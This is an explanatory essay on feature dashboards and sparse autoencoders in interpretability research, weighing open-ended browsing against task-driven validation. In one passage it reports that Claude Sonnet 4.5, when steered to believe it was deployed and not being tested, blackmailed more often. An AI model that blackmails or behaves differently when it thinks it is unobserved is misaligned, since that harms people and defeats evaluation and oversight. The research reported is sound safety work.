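# Browsing model features without a set question: whether it builds researchers' intuition or false understanding

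## What a feature dashboard shows and how researchers browse one

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, study the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. Much of their work consists of reading web pages called feature dashboards, each of which collects texts that activate one small part of a language model. The researcher reads the texts, forms an idea of what that part represents, and goes on to the next page, often with no hypothesis to test or task to finish. Some people in the field think this open-ended browsing is the way to learn what models are like inside, while others think it easily leads researchers to false beliefs.

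### Neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. To do this, it passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers. A neuron is one hidden unit in a layer. It outputs one number for each token, called its activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when its activation is clearly above zero.

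The obvious way to study a neuron is to collect the tokens it fires on and look for what they have in common. This sometimes works well, but often it doesn't. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a small model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found one neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server). Responding to seemingly unrelated things like this is called polysemanticity, and it means an observer learns little from knowing that the neuron is active.

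The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A network with 512 neurons may need to represent many thousands of concepts, but almost none of them appear in any given passage. The network can therefore store each concept as an overlapping pattern across many neurons, which is a direction in the space of activations. The overlap rarely causes confusion because the overlapping concepts seldom appear together. Another neuron in the same small model fires on a mixture of non-English languages, which fits this hypothesis because a passage is normally in one language at a time.

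Superposition may not fully explain why neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out overlapping patterns, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy case of one on/off neuron and four equally common situations, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the model's average loss (its penalty for poor predictions) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires in two situations.

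Either way, single neurons looked like the wrong unit to read, though some researchers disputed this again in 2026. Older statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, search for patterns across many neurons. But Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that these methods cannot return more directions than the layer has dimensions. Superposition implies that there are more directions than that to find.

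### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Nobody writes the dictionary by hand; the SAE learns it from examples. Let x be the list of activations at one layer for one token. The 2023 version then comes down to three lines:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

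loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The top line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix E measures how well x matches one dictionary item, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The output, f, is a list with one number per item, most of them zero. The middle line is the decoder. Each column of D is one item's direction, and the decoder multiplies each direction by that item's number in f and adds the results to give x̂, a reconstruction of x.

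Training minimizes the average loss over billions of tokens. The left-hand term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The other term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the numbers in f multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ leaves fewer items active and makes the copy worse. The formula rewards accuracy and sparsity but doesn't measure meaning, so researchers can only hope that rarely active items will also be ones a person can interpret.

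For *Gemma Scope 2*, a newer public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) penalise ‖f‖₀, the number of active items, instead of the sum of their sizes. They also replace ReLU with a function that sets anything below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. This better separates which items are active from how strongly they are active. Their dictionaries contain from about 16,000 to a million items, which they call "latents" to distinguish what the SAE learned from whatever concepts the model really has. Most writers call a dictionary item a "feature". The concept that a person reads into a feature is its interpretation, and a feature can exist without a correct one.

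In the small model, features were much easier to read than neurons. One of the paper's authors, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 features and neurons on a scale with a maximum of 14, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. Jermyn was the only scorer, and the scale measures how well an interpretation fits the data shown, so this is evidence about readability more than about truth. An automated check also showed an advantage for features, though a smaller one. Anthropic's model Claude was given only a written description and had to pick out the output tokens that the feature or neuron promotes. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

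The dictionary is also an approximation, so dashboards miss some of the model's activity. Running the small model on the SAE's reconstructions preserved 79% of what the neuron layer contributes to prediction. The loss can be severe for large models, and Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting a dictionary of 16 million items into GPT-4 left it predicting text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

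### The parts of a dashboard

Neuronpedia is a public, open-source website where anyone can open these pages. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site was for a while a game in which players submitted more than 10,000 explanations of neurons. Half of these scored higher than GPT-4's. The site shifted its focus to SAEs in early 2024. It covered 11 models in March 2025 and now lists 40, with more than five terabytes of data and a search that covers 50 million features and other directions. Reading them all at a minute a page would take about 95 years of nonstop reading, so anyone browsing the site sees only a sample.

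Feature 21474 in the ninth layer of GPT-2 Small makes a good specimen, because Neuronpedia's page for it is unusually clear.

The main part of a dashboard lists the feature's **top-activating examples**, the passages from a large dataset on which it fires most strongly, with the tokens that activate it highlighted. Readers normally base their first guess about the feature on these examples, though they can be unrepresentative of its weaker responses.

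The **activation histogram** plots how often the feature fires at each strength. A number beside it gives the feature's density, which is the share of tokens on which it fires at all. For feature 21474, the density is 0.130%. The site built the page by running the model on about 3.1 million tokens of web text, so the feature fired on roughly 4,000 tokens, and a reader looks at a few dozen of those.

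**Promoted and suppressed output words.** An active feature makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely, and the dashboard lists the most strongly affected tokens in each group. Multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For feature 21474, the most promoted tokens are Skywalker, Awakens, Vader, Kenobi and Trooper. The most suppressed tokens (Vog, iard, esters, IGF, debian) have no visible theme, which is common and doesn't worry experienced readers. The scores are close to the feature's real effect in a one-layer model, but they are a rougher guide in GPT-2 Small, where later layers still process the signal.

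Few people now write feature labels by hand. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that the site shows a feature's top activations to a language model and asks what the feature is about. Some labels also have a score out of 100 from a further test by a language model. Neuronpedia's newer method gives the model 24 tokens around each activation peak, plus the ten output words the feature most promotes.

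Feature 21474 has two labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo's label is about characters and elements of the Star Wars universe, and GPT-4o mini's is about the Jedi. The tokens the feature promotes include "Trooper" and "Solo", neither of which names a Jedi. This favours the broader label but doesn't settle the matter. The labels diverge further for one feature in Google's Gemma 2, which has three on Neuronpedia: structured formatting or code, tokens that precede numbers and abbreviations, and numbers and separators. It fires on more than 2% of all tokens and promotes "and", "to" and "for". Neuronpedia also has a label for a GPT-2 feature with no activating examples. That label is a speculative sentence from GPT-4 Turbo about what the feature might detect.

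**Live test box.** The reader can type any sentence and see where the feature fires. Typing a sentence about Han Solo and stormtroopers, with no Jedi in it, would be a natural way to choose between the two Star Wars labels. The box is most useful when other parts of the page disagree. On Neuronpedia, both labels for a feature in GPT-2 Small's seventh layer describe it as occurrences of the word "text", but its promoted tokens are "ured", "uality", "area" and "ural", which complete the words "textured", "textuality", "textarea" and "textural". Perhaps the feature fires where "text" begins a longer word. The model reads from left to right and cannot see the ending yet, so it would have to infer this from the earlier words or from how the token is written. Typing "a text message" and "textured wallpaper" with different lead-ins would test this idea.

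### A browsing session

Researchers can browse features in several ways. Neuronpedia has a button that opens a random feature. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) offers a map that groups 16,384 Gemma features into clusters, where readers can quickly see that a great many concern programming. When the Anthropic team published its small model, it told readers that the best way to get a sense of the features was "simply to browse the interface". The team had already held a "Feature Party" where colleagues did this.

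The team also recorded one such exploration, of a feature that anyone can still look up. The feature responds to base64, a way of writing any file as a string of letters, digits and the signs + and /. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature seemed to fire on every token of such strings. In a dictionary of 4,096, three features each fired on some of those tokens, and the team explored why there were three.

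The answer came fairly easily for two of them. One fired mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. They promoted nearly the same tokens, except that the digit feature gave much less weight to further digits. This is because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into a single token, so a single-digit token never has another digit after it.

Feature 1544 had no obvious rule, but the researchers noticed that it responded particularly to the token ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces. Long runs of spaces are common in text and program code and rare in images or compressed files, so the researchers suspected that the feature fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. To test this, they decoded the top-activating examples for all three features. The examples for 1544 contained stretches that decoded to readable characters, and none of the top examples for the other two did.

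As Bricken and colleagues remark, nobody would have thought to ask whether such a small model distinguishes kinds of base64. The check is decent, but it covered only the examples that activated the features most strongly, and because base64 decodes in groups of four characters, the researchers had to pick out the stretch of each string that decoded best. Fresh strings, half of them encoding English and half encoding random bytes, would have tested the guess more strictly.

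### Starting from a task instead

Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to study a network. Researchers can start with its components and look for their roles, or start with a role and look for the component that fills it. Browsing starts with components, while a session with a defined task usually starts with a role.

The work on Arabic script in the same small model comes close to this pattern. The researchers fixed the concept and wrote a scoring rule for it, log(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)), which measures how much more likely a string s is in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole. They focused on the feature most active in that context. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. Over some 40 million tokens, the feature's activity correlated with the score at 0.74. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting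 Arabic text, and holding it at its maximum made the model generate text that fitted the interpretation. The researchers say they chose such features because scripts are easy to score. A rule for "text about fantasy games" would be much harder to write.

Researchers can browse features without comparing them to other methods, but a practical task would require that comparison. If the task were to flag Arabic in a model's input, the feature would have to beat a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations with labelled examples. It would also have to beat a few lines of code that look up which script each character belongs to, and it would surely lose to that code.

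### Intuition and false understanding

Both sides of the dispute use the word "understanding", so it helps to define it as more than a feeling of insight. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. By this standard, an interpretation is a hypothesis until somebody has validated it, however well it fits what the dashboard shows.

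If browsing builds intuition, the effect should be visible in what researchers do. A researcher with good intuition makes better guesses about what to test. When an odd feature fires on digits, she thinks of the tokenizer within minutes rather than days. She recognises artefacts sooner, such as a label on a feature that never fires, and wastes less time on them. She also has a rough sense of what models represent, which can be quite unlike what an outsider would expect. For example, one of the larger dictionaries for the small model contains over a hundred features that fire mainly on the word "the", each in a different context, which the researchers had not expected. In principle, one could measure her intuition by counting how many of her hypotheses survive testing, or by asking her to predict what a new model's dictionary will contain before she opens it.

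A researcher has a false understanding of a feature when they are confident in an interpretation and haven't noticed that it leads to wrong predictions, either about new inputs or about what happens when someone changes the feature. A researcher who guesses wrong, tests the guess and drops it doesn't have a false understanding, and may have learned something.

A researcher can also interpret a feature correctly when it fires and incorrectly when it doesn't. The Arabic feature is specific, since text on which it fires strongly is nearly always in Arabic script. But it is less sensitive. In a random sample, it did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different feature fired instead. A researcher who concludes from the dashboard that the feature fires on Arabic is therefore right, but would be wrong to infer that there is no Arabic where it doesn't fire.

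## The case for looking before measuring

The main case for open-ended looking comes from *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a short March 2024 essay by Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, and Adam Jermyn, who scored the small model's features by hand. They argue that interpretability researchers should treat what they see as a result in its own right, even without numbers. They don't oppose measurement, but they want researchers to keep going back to the raw observations because they think it is easy to get lost, or to fool oneself, with numbers alone.

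### A field without settled hypotheses

The essay starts from the history of science. Biologists discovered cells by looking, and many decades passed before anyone turned that discovery into a measurement such as a white blood cell count. The essay's example of spectral lines, the sharp bands of colour in the light from a heated element, is less convincing, because scientists were both looking at the lines and measuring them long before anyone had a theory to explain them. Anders Ångström measured their wavelengths precisely in the 1860s, and Johann Balmer fitted a formula to hydrogen's lines in 1885. Olah and Jermyn say the lines only really became a quantitative subject when Niels Bohr connected them to electron orbits, which was almost thirty years after Balmer's formula.

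A mature field can rely on numbers because it has few hypotheses left to choose between. To choose between general relativity and a rival theory, Chern-Simons gravity, physicists can measure a quantity for which the two predict different values. In a young field, nobody may have proposed the right hypothesis yet. A nineteenth-century physicist could have tested whether the Sun burns fuel or shrinks under its own weight. Even a precise test would have favoured a wrong answer, because nobody had thought of nuclear fusion.

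Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is at this stage, since its researchers still disagree about whether "features" are the right thing to look for. Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire describes a similar attitude in an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Mechanistic Interpretability*. He uses "hypothesis-free" to mean tinkering with models and asking what structure is there. This can turn up things like the small model's base64 feature.

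The argument shows that somebody has to find new hypotheses, but not that browsing is the best way to find them. Around 1920, Francis Aston's precise measurements of atomic masses showed that a helium atom weighs slightly less than four hydrogen atoms. The idea of fusion in the Sun drew heavily on this result, which looking harder at the Sun would not have revealed.

### What a single number leaves out

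The essay's main illustration is Anscombe's quartet, four datasets of eleven points each that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. On a graph, one is a loose cloud around a sloping line, another is a smooth curve, the third is a perfect straight line with one stray point, and the fourth is a vertical column with a single point far off to the side. Yet in all four, the average of x is 9, the average of y is 7.5 and the correlation between them is about 0.82, so anyone who saw only these statistics would think the datasets were the same.

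A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so summarizing them with one number can hide a lot. Olah and Jermyn are especially critical of papers that define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it with great care. They call this cargo-cult science, Richard Feynman's name for work that copies the outward form of science. Researchers can measure a metric precisely, with small error bars, even if it has nothing to do with the property.

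An SAE can have a reasonable-looking score and still miss almost all of the directions it was trained to recover. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 dictionary items to recover them. Researchers often judge an SAE by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that its reconstruction captures. In the simplest setting, where every direction was equally common, a popular design called BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in its dictionary. A different design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the task was possible.

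Researchers still have practical and social reasons for using single numbers. A line plot works in almost any field, but it needs one number for each point. Richer data needs a purpose-built interface, such as a feature dashboard. Olah and Jermyn compare building these interfaces to early chemists making their own glassware. Other scientists also accept a familiar plot as science, which makes numbers easy to defend even in a field where nobody is sure what they mean.

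### The tanh episode

The essay's own example of misleading numbers comes from Anthropic's work on SAEs. An SAE's sparsity penalty has a side effect, which is that it shrinks the features that stay on. Suppose a single feature has to account for an activation of size a. The SAE picks the value f that minimises (a − f)² + λf, which is f = a − λ/2, so the feature always comes out too weak by λ/2. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes how Jermyn and three colleagues tried to fix this with a different penalty:

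(A/B) tanh(Bf)

A and B are constants that set the strength and shape of the penalty. For barely active features, the penalty works like the old one, with a slope of A. The slope falls to about 7% of A when f reaches 2/B and to almost nothing soon after, so the penalty does little to shrink strongly active features.

The new SAEs did better on the usual measures, often by a wide margin. For a given average number of active features per token, they preserved more of the model's ability to predict text. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. They eventually traced the problem to features that fire very often, some on more than 10% of tokens, over 75 times as often as the Star Wars feature in GPT-2 Small.

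An average can easily hide this. In an invented example, an average of 100 active features per token could come from 100,000 features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens, or from 500 features that each fire on 20% of tokens while all the others stay silent. Anyone who opened a few dashboards from each dictionary would notice the difference at once. The team tried a wide range of values for A and B and several changes to the SAE's design, but could not fix the problem, so they put the idea aside.

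The episode supports the warning about summary statistics, but it is weaker evidence for browsing without a question, because inspecting the features answered a natural question about any new kind of SAE, whether its features are still readable. Once the researchers knew what was wrong, a simple statistic (how often each feature fires) described it well. The inspection also did not show that tanh penalties were a bad idea in general. The team's recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses one again, together with learned activation thresholds like those in Gemma Scope 2.

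The team has also kept using numbers where it has to, since nobody can read every feature after each of dozens of training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues admit that they lack a gold-standard way to assess a dictionary, but they found training loss a useful proxy when they studied how to allocate computing power.

### The signal of structure

To trust what they see, researchers need a way to tell real patterns from imagined ones. Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work. They suggest looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern that cannot have come from noise, the instrument or any other outside source, and so must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody understands it yet. They compare it to statistical significance, but it applies to patterns nobody predicted,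 while a significance test usually applies to a hypothesis chosen in advance. Researchers can invoke it only when the pattern is far too complex to have arisen by chance.

One example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells, published in 1665. A flawed lens can blur or distort an image, but it can't produce rows of little walled boxes. The cells are also convincing no matter how many dull specimens Hooke looked at first, though in most experiments, trying a hundred things and reporting only the best one would ruin the result.

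One example from AI is the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Curve detectors are neurons that respond to curved edges, each at its own orientation, and the weights connecting them form an intricate, regular pattern. Olah and Jermyn accept that people could argue about what the pattern means, but think there is clearly something there. The signal of structure can show that there is something to explain, but not that anyone's explanation is correct.

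They also give an example of a visualization that can mislead. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. With some methods, the map of a dog photograph contains a crisp outline of the dog. That outline was already in the photograph, so it isn't enough to show that the network has learned the dog's shape. When a picture depends on both a network and its input, researchers have to rule out the input as the source of the structure before drawing conclusions about the network.

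### Whether dashboards pass the test

Feature dashboards have the same problem because they mostly show text that people wrote. Articles about Star Wars resemble one another whether or not a model has learned anything about Star Wars. The SAE could also introduce patterns that aren't in the model.

One way to check is to run the same procedure on an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature from its examples, then used the description to judge whether the right tokens were highlighted in other passages. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers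 gave each word in the trained network a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell nearly to chance. Readable features therefore seem to depend more on consistent input than on training.

An SAE may find sparse patterns in a network with random weights because those patterns were already in the text. Suppose the input x is a sparse sum of directions, so that x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying x by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find the sparse pattern. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that sparsity can survive those too.

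The features differed even where the scores didn't. Features in the random networks tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, in late layers as much as in early ones. In the trained networks, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, which suggests they respond to something more abstract. A dashboard where every example contains the same word is therefore weak evidence about what the model has learned, and one where many different words share a theme is better evidence.

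Even features that look abstract need to be interpreted with some care. Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on a trained model, Gemma 2, while holding parts of each SAE at or near random values. In one version, they kept each feature's direction within about 37° of a random starting point, and the features got an average automated score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. Some of the best features from the partly random SAEs seemed to represent ideas such as kindness or future deadlines.

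This result is less damning than it sounds, because that version could still learn which inputs should activate each feature. When the researchers fixed that part at random instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing would give 0.5. This comparison is more relevant to someone reading a dashboard, because that part of the SAE determines which passages appear on the page. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

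Chance also affects what a dictionary contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 features had only 30% of them in common. A feature that appears in just one dictionary isn't necessarily an artefact, since the same activations may be divided up usefully in several ways. But a researcher who finds a striking feature would do well to check whether it appears in a second dictionary.

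Other evidence suggests that dictionaries do capture something about the model. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares SAEs from trained models with SAEs from randomised ones, which had much less in common than SAEs from different trained models. The similarity between the trained models' SAEs therefore can't come only from the text.

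Some parts of a dashboard are less exposed to the saliency-map problem than others. The top-activating examples are passages of human writing, so they could look orderly whatever the network has learned. The calculation of the promoted output words doesn't use any passages, yet for the Star Wars feature these words fit the passages' theme. A network with random output weights would be very unlikely to produce this match. The match is probably the closest thing on an ordinary dashboard to the evidence for the curve detectors, although it doesn't settle which label is right.

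### How Jack Lindsey's team explores

Jack Lindsey leads a team of five at Anthropic that works much as the essay recommends. The best account of its methods is in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, although Google's interpretability researchers favour a different approach. In December 2025, they announced a move towards projects with defined tasks, and the paper compares this with Lindsey's way of working. Lindsey helped with the comparison.

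Lindsey's team picks an interesting question or behaviour and tries things until it understands what is going on. The researchers look at features, train probes, steer the model, and write the beginning of an answer to see how the model continues it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a finding at the end but not particularly helpful before that, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

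One project began when the team wondered what would happen if they steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards thinking that it was in real use and not in a test. The steered model blackmailed more. The researchers took this as a sign that the idea was worth pursuing, but more blackmail would have been a bad target because they wanted an honest measurement of how the model behaves. Stopping the model from mentioning tests would not have been enough as a target either. Several steering directions did that without leading to any blackmail, and the team had to keep experimenting to understand why.

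Christina Lu led another project, which started from a vague question about the nature of "the Assistant", the character that a chatbot plays. Her group spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before noticing that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to correspond to the Assistant. They could then test whether holding the model at a high value in that direction would make it harder to trick into breaking its rules, without making it less capable. Google DeepMind's researchers think the project might have gone nowhere if the group had insisted on a task from the start.

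They call Lindsey's team unusually successful at exploring, for two reasons. The team is among the first to look inside each new Anthropic model and can use private training data, so there is a good chance it will find something interesting wherever it looks. It also has good research taste, meaning a sense of which leads are worth following. They expect most of their readers to have neither advantage, and advise them to set a time limit on exploring and then look for a task that can confirm what they found.

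If researchers acquire taste by exploring, this advice could stop beginners from acquiring it. Google DeepMind's team thinks focused work also builds the necessary skills, and suggests it to anyone who has explored several times without confirming anything interesting. The team bases this judgement on its experience with projects it has run or supervised. Lindsey's successes don't count against it, because they come from a team that already had good taste.

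Lindsey's projects also differ greatly from paging through dashboards. His team changes the model and sees what happens, so they can find out early if an idea is wrong. The Assistant direction came from principal component analysis, and the best steering direction in the Sonnet 4.5 project came from a pair of contrasting prompts. These are good examples of useful exploration, but they provide little support for SAE dashboards in particular.

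### Breakthroughs that nobody could plan

The top comment on the Google DeepMind post makes a broader argument for curiosity. The commenter is almost certainly the AI researcher Richard Ngo, since replies call him Richard and he refers to Ngo's theory of coalitional agency as his own. Ngo argues that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. It would have been worse still if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. Ngo calls this a provocative version of his claim. The milder version is that thinking about impact tends to steer people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity.

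Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, makes a similar point using Galileo. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, describes how Galileo improved the new Dutch spyglass and showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to see, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this was hardly idle curiosity, since Galileo had been thinking for years about the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and edited the post. Galileo had no application in mind, but he did have a question, so he is a poor model for someone browsing random features on Neuronpedia.

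Famous successes are also a biased sample. Newton's curiosity led him to gravity, but also to years of work on alchemy. One commenter replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, which gets less attention in histories of science.

Google DeepMind's team anticipated the objection in an appendix to the post and partly agrees with it. The team accepts that undirected work might produce the most important insights and that some of the field should do it, though its members disagree about how much priority to give it. But it expects the field to do more of this work than is justified, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind. The team therefore thinks one more researcher would usually do more good by moving towards defined problems. It adds that knowing which ideas are great is harder than persevering with them.

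The reply depends on how many researchers already work this way. The team says it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, and has only an impression that most of the field favours curiosity-driven science. The appeal of exploring doesn't show that researchers do too much of it, since they may enjoy it partly because they often find things.

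## The case that browsing produces false understanding

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, then at Facebook AI Research, argued that relying too much on intuition had already misled interpretability researchers. They wrote mostly about image classifiers, three years before Anthropic published its small model. They thought researchers were building intuition from striking pictures and single examples, treating the feeling of understanding as evidence, and making what the paper calls illusory progress. They think intuition is essential for working out what to ask, but they want it to be verified.

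The opening example is the bell curve. In one dimension, most values lie near the middle, but intuition from that case fails in many dimensions. If a point has n coordinates, each drawn from a standard bell curve, its squared distance from the centre averages n. With 768 coordinates, the typical distance is √768, or about 27.7, and nearly every point lies between 25 and 30 from the centre. The cloud is hollow, like a soap bubble. A language model's activations also have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so intuitions from ordinary space can fail there too.

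Leavitt and Morcos use saliency maps as one of their two case studies. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers and found that many saliency methods still drew nearly the same maps. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. People find edges striking, so the maps looked right to them, and Leavitt and Morcos say the methods gave researchers "the answer we wanted to hear". Their other case study is single neurons. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of text, but later work showed that the network could detect sentiment almost as well without it.

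Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to turn such impressions into hypotheses that could turn out to be false. Their example starts with the claim that neurons selective for particular features are the foundation of how networks function, which no experiment could refute because "foundation" is so vague. A slightly better hypothesis is that selective neurons exist, but finding some wouldn't show that they matter. A better one is that removing them will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest is that removing curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on round objects, and will lower it more the more selective the neurons are. It also includes an alternative, which is that if the network relies more on patterns spread across many neurons, removing one of those patterns should do more damage than removing selective neurons.

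A discovery made by browsing usually takes the form "this model has a feature for X", which is close to the weak version. Even if true, it may explain little about how the model works. Researchers have also since documented several ways a dashboard can make a false interpretation look true.

### Patterns that change with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe an illusion that nearly misled them. They studied BERT, an early Google language model whose final layer represents a whole sentence as 768 numbers, which they call neurons. They ran it on 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They could then list the sentences that gave each neuron its highest values.

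The top sentences for neuron 221 in the Quora data are questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears, so anyone looking at them would conclude that the neuron has something to do with song titles. In the Wikipedia passages, the top sentences are about events on particular dates, including the Battle of Britain and a record deal signed by Queen. In the novels, they describe characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each list looks convincing alone, but no obvious interpretation covers all three.

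To find out how common this was, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top sentences or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and in only 14% of the random ones, so the patterns weren't just imagined. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions. Across the four sources, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

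The explanation is mostly geometric. BERT represents similar sentences with similar numbers, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be close together and have something in common. Similarly, the ten most north-easterly towns in France mostly have German-sounding names and those in Spain mostly have Catalan ones, but "north-east" means neither German nor Catalan. Each of the four sources also occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the cluster of sentences at the far end of a direction differs from source to source.

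Some directions in BERT do have a consistent meaning. The researchers also split the sentences into five bands, from a neuron's lowest values to its highest, and looked for words whose frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, this happened in all four sources. If the order of the bands were random, the chance of this for any given pair would be (2/5!)⁴, or less than one in a million. Even so, a list of top sentences is a poor way to find these directions.

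The result also doesn't carry over directly to SAE features. The 768 numbers are coordinates of BERT's output, and BERT's training has no equivalent of the sparsity penalty that keeps each SAE feature near zero most of the time. Still, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, which takes little effort. Neuronpedia built its page for the Star Wars feature from web text, and a reader could paste passages from novels, news reports and film scripts into the live test box to see whether the interpretation holds.

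### Precision and recall

Even within one dataset, the strongest examples can be unrepresentative. Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 tokens, and the 20 tokens on which it fires most strongly are all in legal text. A reader who sees those 20 will probably call it a legal feature. But only 3,000 of the 10,000 tokens are in legal text, and the dataset contains 50,000 legal tokens in total. This gives two numbers:

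precision = 3,000 / 10,000 = 30%

recall = 3,000 / 50,000 = 6%

Precision is the share of the feature's firings that fit the interpretation. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires. This feature has low precision because 70% of its firings are outside legal text, so a firing doesn't show that the text is legal. Its recall is also low. It misses 94% of legal tokens, so researchers can't rely on it to find legal text.

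The reader has noticed a real association but greatly overestimated its strength. If the dataset has a million tokens, the feature fires on 6% of the legal tokens and about 0.7% of the others, so it is roughly eight times as likely to fire on a legal token.

Precision is easy to check. A researcher can draw a random sample from everything the feature fires on, including weak responses, and count how many examples are legal text. Recall is harder to check because the 47,000 legal tokens the feature missed don't appear among its examples. The researcher has to find legal text by some other means and then see how often the feature fires on it.

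*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports both measurements for automated descriptions. Researchers at OpenAI had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and to score how well each description predicted the neuron's activations. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. They had another model write sentences containing things each description covered, and searched a large body of text for things that made each neuron fire.

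The neurons fired on 64% of the things their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50% of the things that made the neurons fire. Huang and colleagues treat the description as a prediction about the neuron, so they call the first figure precision and the second recall. The names are reversed in the legal example because the feature is the predictor there. One neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week failed to fire on a sentence about Thursday but fired on one about the Declaration of Independence.

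A description this inaccurate can still get a high score because the scoring used only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but this will affect the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%. Among the 300 neurons, descriptions with higher scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

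Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as their descriptions suggested. They replaced a neuron's value with its value on a different input, such as one with a different year, and looked for a matching change in the model's answer. They found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their descriptions implied. This is a demanding test for a single neuron, because the model may store the same information in many places.

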